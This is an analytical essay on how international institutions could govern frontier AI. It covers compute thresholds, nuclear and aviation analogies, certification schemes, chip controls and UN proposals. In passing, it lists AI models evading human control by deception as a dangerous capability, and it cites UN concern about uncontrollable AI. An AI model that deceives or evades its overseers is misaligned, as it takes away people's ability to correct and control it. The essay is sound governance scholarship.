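The best known of these proposals came from the developer OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), posted on 22 May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for systems far more capable than even human-level general AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find these projects. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law.

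The post also suggested that the leading developers coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. The new organisation would back such a limit, which would give it far more power than inspection alone.

The three founders also wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and to let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say. Developers below the threshold should need no licences or audits. The founders thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and worried that applying the same standards to weaker systems would dilute the agency's attention. This narrow scope is a reasonable answer to the old complaint that AI is too varied to regulate, and it also meant that the agency would impose nothing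 on the products OpenAI was then selling.

Part of the post's reasoning counts against its own design. The founders thought it would be very hard to stop superintelligence because it was getting cheaper to build and the number of developers was rising rapidly. The same trends would make it harder for an agency to work by watching a few large projects.

Three weeks later, on 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would be "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (Global News), but that only member states could create it (Seed Daily). At the Security Council's first debate on AI, on 18 July, he welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models (Guterres 2023, *Secretary-General's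 remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*).

The first of these organisations carries out inspections, the second sets standards for air travel and the third reviews research. Guterres also wanted the new entity to help countries benefit from AI and to support research for development, so his proposal was broader than OpenAI's, though he had adopted its comparison. Later in 2023, scholars began to work out which existing institution suited which job.

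### Two definitions of the frontier

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) defined the narrower subject, frontier AI models, as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, like the language models behind chatbots. The paper's 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each recipient, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

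The definition leaves out some dangerous software. Researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. That system does one job, so Anderljung and colleagues would leave it to more targeted laws. Their definition covers models that *could* be dangerous, because a developer may not discover what a model can do until after training it, or even after releasing it. They thought regulators should assume that the next generation of leading models might qualify.

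Some of the contributors preferred to define the frontier as development that aims at new and broad capabilities. A regulator could then identify a frontier project without first proving it dangerous. The safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 took a similar approach. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), they cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The paper also finds that there is still no agreed definition of frontier AI and that some critics dismiss the term as hype.

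A body's founders would have to choose between the two definitions, because they lead to different lists of companies. Defining the frontier as the best models of the day limits it to a few developers, but a model that led the field in 2023 would fall outside the body's remit by 2026 even if it remained just as dangerous. Defining it by dangerous capability will bring in more developers as the technology gets cheaper, although better defences may also make some old models safe to ignore. The case for a small, strict organisation usually relies on both the short list from the first definition and the grave danger from the second.

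### Computing thresholds

A regulator that wants to act before a model exists can ask how much computation the developer plans to use, since it cannot yet test what the model can do. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Anderljung and colleagues gave a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP as one possible threshold, though they made no definite recommendation. Training computation is a simple and objective measure that developers know in advance, and it tends to rise with a model's abilities. It is also expensive, so developers above the threshold can probably afford to comply.

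Governments adopted different thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 included a training-cost threshold of $100 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes all such thresholds as pragmatic compromises, because most risks vary continuously rather than changing sharply at a cutoff.

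Proposals for international agreements differ even more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which give figures for computing power. Two would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP, one above 10^25 and one above 10^24. The strictest would also license or monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP upwards and clusters of as few as sixteen advanced Nvidia chips. A limit that low would cover university laboratories and start-ups, so the international body would no longer deal with only a few parties.

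Thresholds also become outdated in two ways that call for opposite corrections. The computation that frontier developers use has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), while better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for any given ability. Suppose that this requirement halves every year, which is an invented rate, and that a regulator in 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because a model trained with that much could be dangerous. By 2026 a developer could reach the same ability with about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of the threshold, and the rule would not apply. A company that started at 10^25 in 2023 and kept pace with the frontier would by then have multiplied its largest run by 64, to 6.4 × 10^26. An unchanged threshold would therefore cover more and more developers and still miss models as dangerous as those it was meant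 to catch. Raising it would reduce the number of companies covered, but catching the dangerous models would require lowering it.

Developers can also add capability after the main training run. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos to list four ways of staying under a threshold. A developer can adapt a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use far more computation when running the model, for example by having it reason at length or try many answers. Ansari suggests that with the last method, a capability that would ordinarily need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24. None of the threshold rules imposes a duty based on computation used this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the computation used for pre-training, the first and long the largest stage of training, as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong,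 and recommends that any legal threshold be easy to change.

The European Commission can already change its threshold by delegated act, without a new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that an expert panel regularly revise international limits. The ozone treaty's regular adjustments are a precedent. An AI panel would still have to decide whether to cover only a few developers or to add more as the danger spread. It would also need reliable figures, and existing rules rely on developers' own reports. Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful for deciding which models to examine but inadequate as a system of control.

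### The atomic agency as a model

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that governments do not divert it to weapons. Most of its inspection work rests on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful technology.

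Each non-nuclear state declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors visit the sites, compare the records with what they find, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. If the records do not match or a state obstructs the inspectors, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which decides on any penalty. The agency can detect a breach but cannot stop it. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declaration, but the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The Carnegie Endowment still judges the agency's overall record impressive.

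*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The comparison works best for physical inputs. Bomb makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, and developers of frontier models need large numbers of advanced chips. Only a few countries can make either. According to the Carnegie Endowment, more than 90 per cent of specialised AI chips come from the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In one of the reviewed works, Mauricio Baker concludes that governments could make verifying an AI treaty about as manageable as nuclear verification if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance.

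Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find a hidden stock harder to detect than one of nuclear material. The likeness weakens further once a developer has trained a model. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a file that can be copied, and using a copy takes far less hardware than training the model did. Guterres told the Security Council that AI tools can move around the world leaving very little trace. He added that powerful models were already available to the public and that private companies play a leading role with few parallels in other strategic technologies. The treaty on nuclear weapons, by contrast, is a bargain between governments about programmes that governments mostly ran.

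The political conditions also differ. By 1945 everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas governments still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. Even after Hiroshima, the first plan for international control failed. The United States' Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study the review includes, argue that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

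The treaty also does not oblige the five nuclear powers to accept inspection, although they have opened some civilian sites voluntarily. The agency OpenAI proposed, by contrast, would have had to inspect the leading developers, most of them in the United States and China. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union, after four decades of rivalry, let each other's inspectors onto their territory without a world organisation.

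*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* still defends the comparison. Its main finding is that scholars mostly use nuclear history to describe strategic problems, identify mistakes and make ambitious ideas discussable, none of which requires the two technologies to be alike. The events of summer 2023 support the last of these uses, since a company's suggestion reached the Security Council in eight weeks. The atomic agency is much less useful as a design for an institution.

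### The six considerations for a narrower subject

Cihon, Maas and Kemp compared centralised and fragmented governance for AI in general. Limiting the subject to frontier AI changes what each of their considerations implies.

| Consideration | What improves for a single body | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | It could make access to advanced chips depend on compliance | The states that control the chips could turn the same leverage against it |
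| Efficiency and participation | A few developers make a few large training runs, which one team of experts could follow | Most countries have no such developer and little influence over the agenda |
| Slowness and brittleness | The agenda is shorter and fewer governments must agree | Thresholds date quickly, and the firms to be regulated hold most of the expertise |
| Breadth against depth | Strict rules need only the states that host developers or make chips | The United States and China are both indispensable |
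| Forum shopping | Few other countries could host a very large training run | Either leading state could leave, or keep a subject off the agenda |
| Policy coordination | A severe accident is a danger that all members share | Rules on trade, data and military technology would still overlap with the body's own |

Narrowing the focus to frontier AI most affects the trade-off between broad membership and strict rules, because strict rules on frontier training would need few members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can carry out such training runs, once or twice a year. It also suggests that countries might earn access to the latest chips by taking part in regulation.

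The shared danger also strengthens the case for a single body. Keohane and Victor expected powerful states to demand a single institution when their interests on an issue were similar. The United States and China share an interest in avoiding an AI disaster that harms both, but each also wants to have the better models, and the same chips and laboratories serve both purposes. A body for frontier AI would therefore meet Keohane and Victor's condition only in part, and only if both governments believed that the danger was real.

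The risk of regulatory capture grows as the subject narrows from all of AI to frontier AI, because few people outside the regulated firms understand the technology well enough to challenge them. Anderljung and colleagues warn that their own proposal could lead to capture, that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, and that governments could abuse their control over development. They recommend seeking detailed advice from academics and campaign groups before writing the rules, and designing institutions that can challenge private influence. Several of these researchers worked for leading developers, and an international body would probably recruit from the same small group of experts.

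### How long the number of developers will stay small

The case for a narrow body assumes that few organisations can produce dangerous models. Open-weight models put this in doubt, because anyone can download such a model, run it on their own machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the American model Ergo, from Amazon, was 177 days behind. Using a different measure, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap in its index was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

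If these lags persist, an agency that discovered a dangerous capability in a proprietary model would have a few months before people could download a comparable model. A treaty body that meets once a year could miss that whole period. However, the lags are measured by general ability, and a model can match another's average score without matching it on the task that worries a regulator.

The companies that trained Kimi and Ergo both had access to a great deal of computing power, and an agency with Chinese and American members could in principle inspect both. It would also need authority over the release of models, which governments may find harder to grant than authority over training, because many researchers and smaller firms depend on open models and China's developers gain customers abroad by publishing theirs. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that if millions of people could create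 frontier models, the best approach might shift towards regulating use and protecting society against misuse. That work would fall to health services, banks and police forces, and would bring back the variety of regulators that the narrow definition had removed.

### What falls outside

Guterres endorsed an AI agency on the day he launched a policy brief on hate speech and false information online. The United Nations' *Launch of Policy Brief on Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* (2023) warned that alarm over generative AI must not obscure the damage digital technologies were already doing. A frontier AI agency would do little about that damage. It also would not help people rejected by biased recruitment software or wrongly identified by police facial recognition, since neither technology needs a frontier model.

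Supporters of the narrow approach accept this. Anderljung and colleagues describe their proposal as one part of a wider set of policies, and OpenAI's post proposed leaving ordinary systems to society's usual methods. The objection is about attention and money. Governments have few officials who understand AI, and a prestigious international agency could absorb them. But national law can deal with most everyday harms, which makes frontier AI a better candidate for an international body, whether or not its risks matter more.

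Poorer countries have a stronger complaint about an agency that only restricted frontier training. The Carnegie Endowment observes that their policy discussions have tended to focus on how AI could help them develop, and that they have had little representation in prominent initiatives. Such an agency would protect them from a danger that few of them rank first, while letting the existing leaders decide who else could train frontier models.

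The nuclear treaty dealt with this problem by promising access to peaceful technology. In 2024 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar bargain for AI, called Chips for Peace. Participating states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and restrict the supply of chips to states that refused to take part. Such a bargain is harder to enforce than the nuclear one. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb, so a country seeking nuclear technology had no other supplier to turn to. The Carnegie Endowment points out that if the United States attached conditions to AI, China might supply it without them. Promising to share benefits would also widen the agency's mandate again, because its members would have to settle who pays for data centres and training as well as what counts as safe.

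### Two spheres of advanced AI

Another objection is that even advanced AI covers more than one subject. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, divides artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at or above human ability across many fields, into two classes. "Low" AGI covers systems that companies sell to the public and regulators can examine, while "high" AGI covers systems that states build in secret for defence and intelligence, to gain an advantage over rivals. The terms come from an old distinction in international relations between the high politics of security and the low politics of trade and technical cooperation.

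Max argues that only the commercial sphere resembles a regime complex, in which several institutions govern one issue. There, standards bodies, the EU's AI Act, company ethics boards and American technical guidance overlap, and participants broadly accept that AI systems should be transparent and that someone should be accountable for them. In the military sphere, Max instead finds rival programmes with opposed aims, such as NATO's and China's, or American export controls on chips and China's drive to make its own. Max expects the two spheres to continue side by side, with cooperation on commercial standards and unmanaged competition over strategic systems.

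If this is right, it weakens the case for both sides of the older debate. A network of overlapping institutions would govern the easier half of the problem, while a central agency for frontier AI would target the half where governments trust each other least. Max therefore doubts proposals for a moratorium or international control of computing power, since the obstacles would go beyond poor design or a lack of diplomatic will.

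However, the boundary between the spheres is unstable, as Max recognises. Governments can move a technology across it by declaring it a matter of national security, as the United States did with advanced chips in its export controls of October 2022. Frontier models are close to the boundary because the same companies sell them to consumers and governments, and a model good at finding software flaws is useful to both banks and intelligence agencies. The narrow definition of 2023 covered these models because they might be dangerous, and security ministries want them for the same reason.

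Max's main evidence that cooperation in one sphere can survive conflict in the other is Tom Casier's 2020 study of EU-Russia relations, which found that trade and energy links continued despite a deep political crisis. Two years later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the EU sharply reduced its purchases of Russian gas. Commercial cooperation on AI may be just as vulnerable to a crisis between the United States and China. The claim that rivals cannot build institutions for strategic technology is also too strong, because the Soviet Union and the United States did so for nuclear weapons, with inspectors, while each was preparing to fight the other. But they had first become convinced that neither could win, and nobody has yet persuaded the American and Chinese governments that the same is true of AI.

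## 2023: The models of international institution

By the summer of 2023, OpenAI's founders and António Guterres had between them proposed three very different organisations as models for an AI body. The choice between one body and several therefore depended partly on which of those organisations' functions a single body could combine and still perform well. Over the following months, researchers made good progress in listing the functions but much less in deciding which belonged together.

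### Eight functions and four institutions

In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) listed eight functions that international efforts might perform. Four concern the technology: researching safety, building expert agreement about benefits and risks, developing frontier systems, and giving countries access to them. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. Existing efforts covered only part of the list. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI worked on expert agreement, ISO and the IEC wrote standards, and American, Japanese and Dutch export controls kept some chips and chip-making equipment from China. Almost no one was helping states apply standards or monitoring their compliance.

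The paper's eleven contributors, some of them from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sorted the functions into four model institutions. They did not claim this grouping was the best, and they left open whether governments should found new bodies or give the work to existing ones.

A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess what advanced AI can do and how to manage it. Its precedents include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the scientific panel of the ozone regime. Ho and colleagues saw two difficulties. First, there was little research to assess, whereas the IPCC's latest assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. Second, governments nominate the IPCC's experts, and a commission chosen the same way would have no mature science to protect it from political pressure. They thought the aim was worthwhile in most circumstances but suspected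 that quicker, less formal advisory panels might suit the pace of AI better. The UN's later scientific panel on AI is a version of this model.

The second institution, an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, would set safety standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement, through audits of national regulators, to inspections of data centres partly modelled on nuclear safeguards. States would be less likely to agree to more intrusive monitoring. Standards bodies also work slowly, and some states would need a reason to join. It would be hard to decide which models to cover, because those at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A small club of like-minded states could make decisions faster, but it might then find it harder to recruit others.

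A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them to countries that the market serves badly. The closest precedent is Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and charities that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries. More speculatively, states could earn access by accepting safety rules. But poor countries lack trained people and infrastructure as well as access to models, and the Collaborative could spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones.

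The last model, the AI Safety Project, resembles CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models to work together on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. Its main obstacle is that companies may refuse access for fear of having their models copied. It might also draw safety researchers away from the companies whose systems most need them, although Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments to prevent this.

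### Seven models and forty-nine proposals

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. The review gives several precedents and proposals for each model, and the table shows one of each.

| Model | Precedent | A proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | An observatory with a shared incident database and a yearly report |
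| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD | Erdélyi and Goldsmith's forum for soft law |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | The coordinator in the 2019 submission to the UN panel |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | OpenAI's agency for superintelligence |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | A board to limit the geopolitical shocks of AI |
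| International joint research | CERN | A joint laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced systems |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi | Ho and colleagues' Collaborative |

Compared with the four institutions described by Ho and colleagues, the list separates political agreement, policy coordination and enforcement, and adds emergency response. This separation is useful because states might accept a forum for discussion long before they accept inspectors.

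Institutions with the same function can be centralised to different degrees. For joint research, the review includes a shared facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips, open to researchers from allied countries, and Charlotte Stix's plan for a European headquarters linked to laboratories that would do most of the work. Andrea Miotti proposes a single international laboratory and a worldwide moratorium on anyone else's training runs above a set size. All three proposals cite or resemble CERN, but only Miotti's would put one institution in control of the field.

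Maas and Villalobos treat the combination of functions as a subject for further research. They sketch four possible hybrids:

- a scientific consortium that assesses research, conducts it and shares the results;
- a forum that builds both scientific and political agreement, and might also respond to emergencies;
- a regulator that coordinates national policies and verifies compliance;
- a control body that limits the spread of dangerous systems and decides who may have access to them.

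They do not assess how well any of these would work. They also do not decide whether a new institution should be tightly centralised or should orchestrate the work of many others, though they list this among the main open questions. Maas again listed the choice between one world AI organisation and many as a key question in a 2024 talk, *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*.

Nuclear governance offers precedents both for combining promotion with regulation and for separating them. The IAEA's dual mandate let governments offer nuclear technology in exchange for inspection. But the United States abolished its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because critics thought an agency responsible for promoting nuclear power could not regulate it strictly. An AI body that had to show how many countries used its models might likewise hesitate to declare one of them too dangerous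 to share. Separate bodies would avoid this conflict of interest, but a state refused by the regulator might turn to the distributor.

The number of proposals for new institutions is weak evidence of the balance of scholarly opinion, because Maas and Villalobos set out to collect such proposals. They mostly left aside plans to rely on national laws with effects abroad, apply existing international law, or adapt existing organisations, and supporters of a plural order tend to favour these plans. They also warn that governments in recent years have often preferred extending old arrangements to founding new ones.

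### A body that certifies countries

In August 2023, Trager, Harack and colleagues described one institution in much more detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They limited it to civilian AI, meaning everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence, because they judged that private companies led the field and that arms control would take longer. Their organisation shares the initials IAIO with Erdélyi and Goldsmith's but has a different purpose. It would certify countries, and members could refuse to trade in AI with countries that lacked a certificate.

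The model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground aircraft. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the European Union have related policies. Any state whose airlines want to fly to these markets therefore has a strong reason to supervise those airlines properly.

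The AI version would work in five steps:

1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up national regulators and help other countries do the same.
2. The IAIO, working with regulators and companies, writes minimum standards. For example, it might require national licences for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
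3. The IAIO checks whether each country has put the standards into law and whether its regulator can enforce them.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified ones, or whose supply chains do. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries.
5. After some time, the IAIO may make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that goes on trading freely with outsiders loses its own certificate.

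The optional fifth step would write the restrictions into every member's law, so that they applied automatically. Punishing a violator usually harms the country that does it, so each government waits for another to act, a common weakness of international agreements. With automatic restrictions, governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues admit that this stronger version would be harder to launch. It could also unravel if a few large markets left.

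| Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Writing minimum standards | IAIO, with regulators and companies |
| Auditing and certifying countries | IAIO |
| Licensing developers and data centres | National regulators |
| Monitoring companies | National regulators, or the IAIO if a state asks |
| Penalising companies | National authorities |
| Restricting imports and exports | National governments |

The main reason for leaving companies to national regulators is secrecy. Testing a frontier model can require knowledge of how its developer built it, and neither the United States nor China would want an international inspector to pass that knowledge to a rival. Some risk of leaks would remain, because the people who write the standards also need to understand the newest methods. The optional monitoring service is meant for countries that cannot afford their own technical agency.

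The design would also make the institution quicker to set up. According to Trager and colleagues, the IAIO would not need special treaty powers because its influence would come from national trade laws. They proposed that a global summit set the milestones and that governments agree on the structure within six months, with a smaller group starting first if necessary. The summit Britain held that November produced no such plan.

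### How certification would affect a company's choice

The invented company in the earlier example would gain by moving its laboratory abroad, as long as it could still sell at home. Under certification, if it moved to an uncertified country, it would save $200 million on compliance but lose the home market, worth $600 million in profit, and every other certified market. If it moved to another certified country, it would keep those markets but save little, because the same minimum standards would apply there. Certification would thus enforce standards for AI development by restricting where companies could sell.

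This proposal is the best answer to regulatory arbitrage among those made in 2023, and it needs only one central body with modest powers. But customs officers can stop an aircraft more easily than they can discover that a foreign accounting program uses an uncertified model, and Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to evolve to deal with software. Like any other rule on sale, an import ban also does not reach models that nobody sells. Chip restrictions would make such models harder to train, as long as no other supplier stepped in.

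China's absence would leave a bigger gap. Its companies could rely on a large home market and on sales to other uncertified countries, so exclusion would hurt them much less than it would hurt a developer in a small state. Withdrawing a certificate from the United States would be harder still, since its trading partners would have to give up many of the leading models. The aviation system works partly because other countries can usually do without the one that falls short. Trager and colleagues recognise that the permanent members of the Security Council have more divergent interests on AI than on aviation or nuclear weapons, so they consider making the IAIO an independent non-profit organisation outside the UN, with board seats for both leading AI states and others.

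They do cite some evidence that the mechanism can work elsewhere. A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were more likely to succeed. However, states may put trade sanctions mainly into treaties they already intend to keep.

### Who benefits

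While others were designing new organisations, Veale, Matus and Gorwa (2023) reviewed a wider range of governance activity in *AI and Global Governance*, including ethics councils, industry rules, contracts and licences, technical standards, international agreements, and national laws with effects abroad. They urged anyone studying these arrangements to keep asking who benefits from them.

In *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Michael Veale and Robert Gorwa about the review in June, before Ho and Trager and their colleagues published. Gorwa argued that global governance is not necessarily good in itself, because frameworks can compete and companies or governments can cite an international initiative as a reason for legislators to hold back. Veale objected to treating AI as a model in a box for some agency to look after. Veale argued that most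 of the danger comes from how organisations use the technology, for example when a company's system changes what a teacher or a doctor does and takes profit from their work, and that an international agency would probably never work in enough detail to deal with that.

Both also doubted that inviting poorer countries to meetings would give them much influence. Gorwa cited what the researcher Marie-Therese Png calls a paradox of participation, in which organisations include people from the Global South on the surface without shifting control to them.

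Veale's objection is strong against an agency for all of AI, but much weaker against one that tests whether a frontier model can help make a biological weapon, because the model's abilities matter a great deal to that risk. The question of who benefits applies to both kinds of agency. Under certification, a country that had little say in the standards could lose its AI exports for failing to meet them. Free or cheap monitoring would lower the cost of complying without giving that country more control. Ho and colleagues' Safety Project would depend on agreements with the leading developers, who could decide which models outsiders saw. The certification plan partly answers Gorwa's fear that global rules will displace national ones, because it sets minimum standards and lets countries express their own values in law.

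### What the taxonomies kept from 2020

Ho and colleagues do not cite the 2020 comparison by Cihon, Maas and Kemp, but they raise several of the same concerns. They worry that standards will come too slowly, and they weigh the choice between a small club that can act and a broad membership that others will accept. Trager and colleagues address companies that relocate and exporters that undercut one another. The 2023 proposals are much more detailed than the 2020 paper about what each institution would do and what would make states take part.

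The comparison between centralised and fragmented governance largely disappeared. Ho and colleagues judge each model on its own merits and give a single paragraph to combining them, noting that the Commission and the Safety Project would make an obvious pair. They do not ask whether four bodies would be better than one, or what would happen if governments played the bodies against each other.

If the Commission reported that a type of model had become dangerous, its relationship to the governments that could act might matter more than the quality of its science. In the ozone regime, scientists report to the same governments that vote on controls, whereas the IPCC is separate from the climate convention, whose members decide for themselves what to do with its findings. Ho and colleagues cite both panels as precedents without discussing this difference. They also overlook the competition for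 scarce experts, which Cihon and colleagues had stressed in 2020. The Commission, the Safety Project and the Governance Organisation would all want the same few people, and two or three of these bodies would ask the same companies for access to their models.

Ho and colleagues connect some of their proposed institutions. States might have to accept the safety rules before joining the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would discourage them from seeking technology from one institution while ignoring another. Their taxonomy is also a reasonable first step, since comparing one body with several requires knowing what the bodies are for. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* starts from their four models and suggests that a group of technologically advanced countries could run a CERN-like project better than the UN could, while the UN is better placed to work on technical standards and ethics.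 This is an argument for several institutions, based on who has the relevant capabilities.

### Belfield's four linked institutions

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge linked the proposed institutions more closely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in 2024 and posted in July 2025, describes four institutions that depend on one another through access to advanced chips.

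Belfield's first proposal is national regulation of frontier developers. Governments would start by requiring notice of large training runs and might eventually require approval before a run begins and again before release. A company that refused to comply could not accumulate the chips it needed. The second, an International AI Agency, would harmonise and monitor these national systems, promote research and share benefits. Under the third, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Under the fourth, the United States, its allies and companies would form a partnership to carry out frontier training runs at secure sites. Belfield thinks this partnership could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by a single company or state.

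Together, the agency and the chip agreement resemble the certification plan of Trager and colleagues, except that the export controls have a separate agreement. Belfield mainly adds an explicit rule for how one institution's decision affects the next. If the agency found a country's regulation inadequate, the chip agreement would determine the consequence, without diplomats having to negotiate between the two bodies. Governments could also build the institutions one at a time, which Belfield expects to take years or decades.

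Chips are a plausible point of control because few companies make them. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each item that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The largest training runs also need enormous sites. Belfield estimates that a run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computation of OpenAI's GPT-4 would draw about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

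Because all four institutions depend on control of advanced chips, they could also fail together, which removes one of the main advantages of having several. All four would weaken if countries could make their own advanced chips, or if developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would make the scheme much less attractive.

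The partnership also raises a political problem, because China would have little reason to trust the arrangement. The United States and its allies would run the leading AI project while controlling the chips that other countries needed, and the agency would have to judge that project as strictly as competing ones. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last of five phases, after the allies have brought their remaining projects into the partnership.

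## 2023 to 2025: The argument for several linked institutions

Belfield wanted governments to build his four institutions one at a time, and by 2024 many policy analysts had also come to favour a gradual approach. Fewer expected a single agency, at least in the near term, and more asked how several bodies could divide the work.

### The UN advisory body

In October 2023 António Guterres, who had welcomed the idea of an AI agency that summer, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. Their terms of reference included considering a new international agency. In their interim report, which the UN (2023) released on 21 December, they listed seven functions for international governance, such as watching for emerging risks. They assumed that several institutions would share these functions, but did not decide how closely to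 link those institutions.

The members made seven recommendations in their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

| Recommendation | Task |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report every year on AI's abilities and risks, with extra reports on new dangers |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare rules and share reports of serious incidents |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and find the gaps |
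| Capacity development network | Link training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data |
| Global fund | Help pay for computing, testing tools and data in countries that lack them |
| Data framework | Agree on principles and model contracts for training data |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General |

None of these could bind a government or inspect a company. The members wanted the office to act as "glue", with some staff on loan from existing UN agencies. They saw it as one part of a regime complex of governments, companies and other networks.

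The members did not recommend an agency. In their consultations they had found that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Governments' reluctance was plain in 2024, but the strength of the case was a matter of judgement, and the members listed developments that might change it: the prospect of AI that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. Governments might then want an agency to set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses.

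The members also warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, they might respond too late. They proposed that experts keep watch, possibly through the scientific panel. But they set no measurements for the warning signs, and governments would still have to negotiate after a warning. Controls grew slowly in the members' own example, chemical weapons. Limits began with the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, and governments did not agree on a full ban with inspections until 1993.

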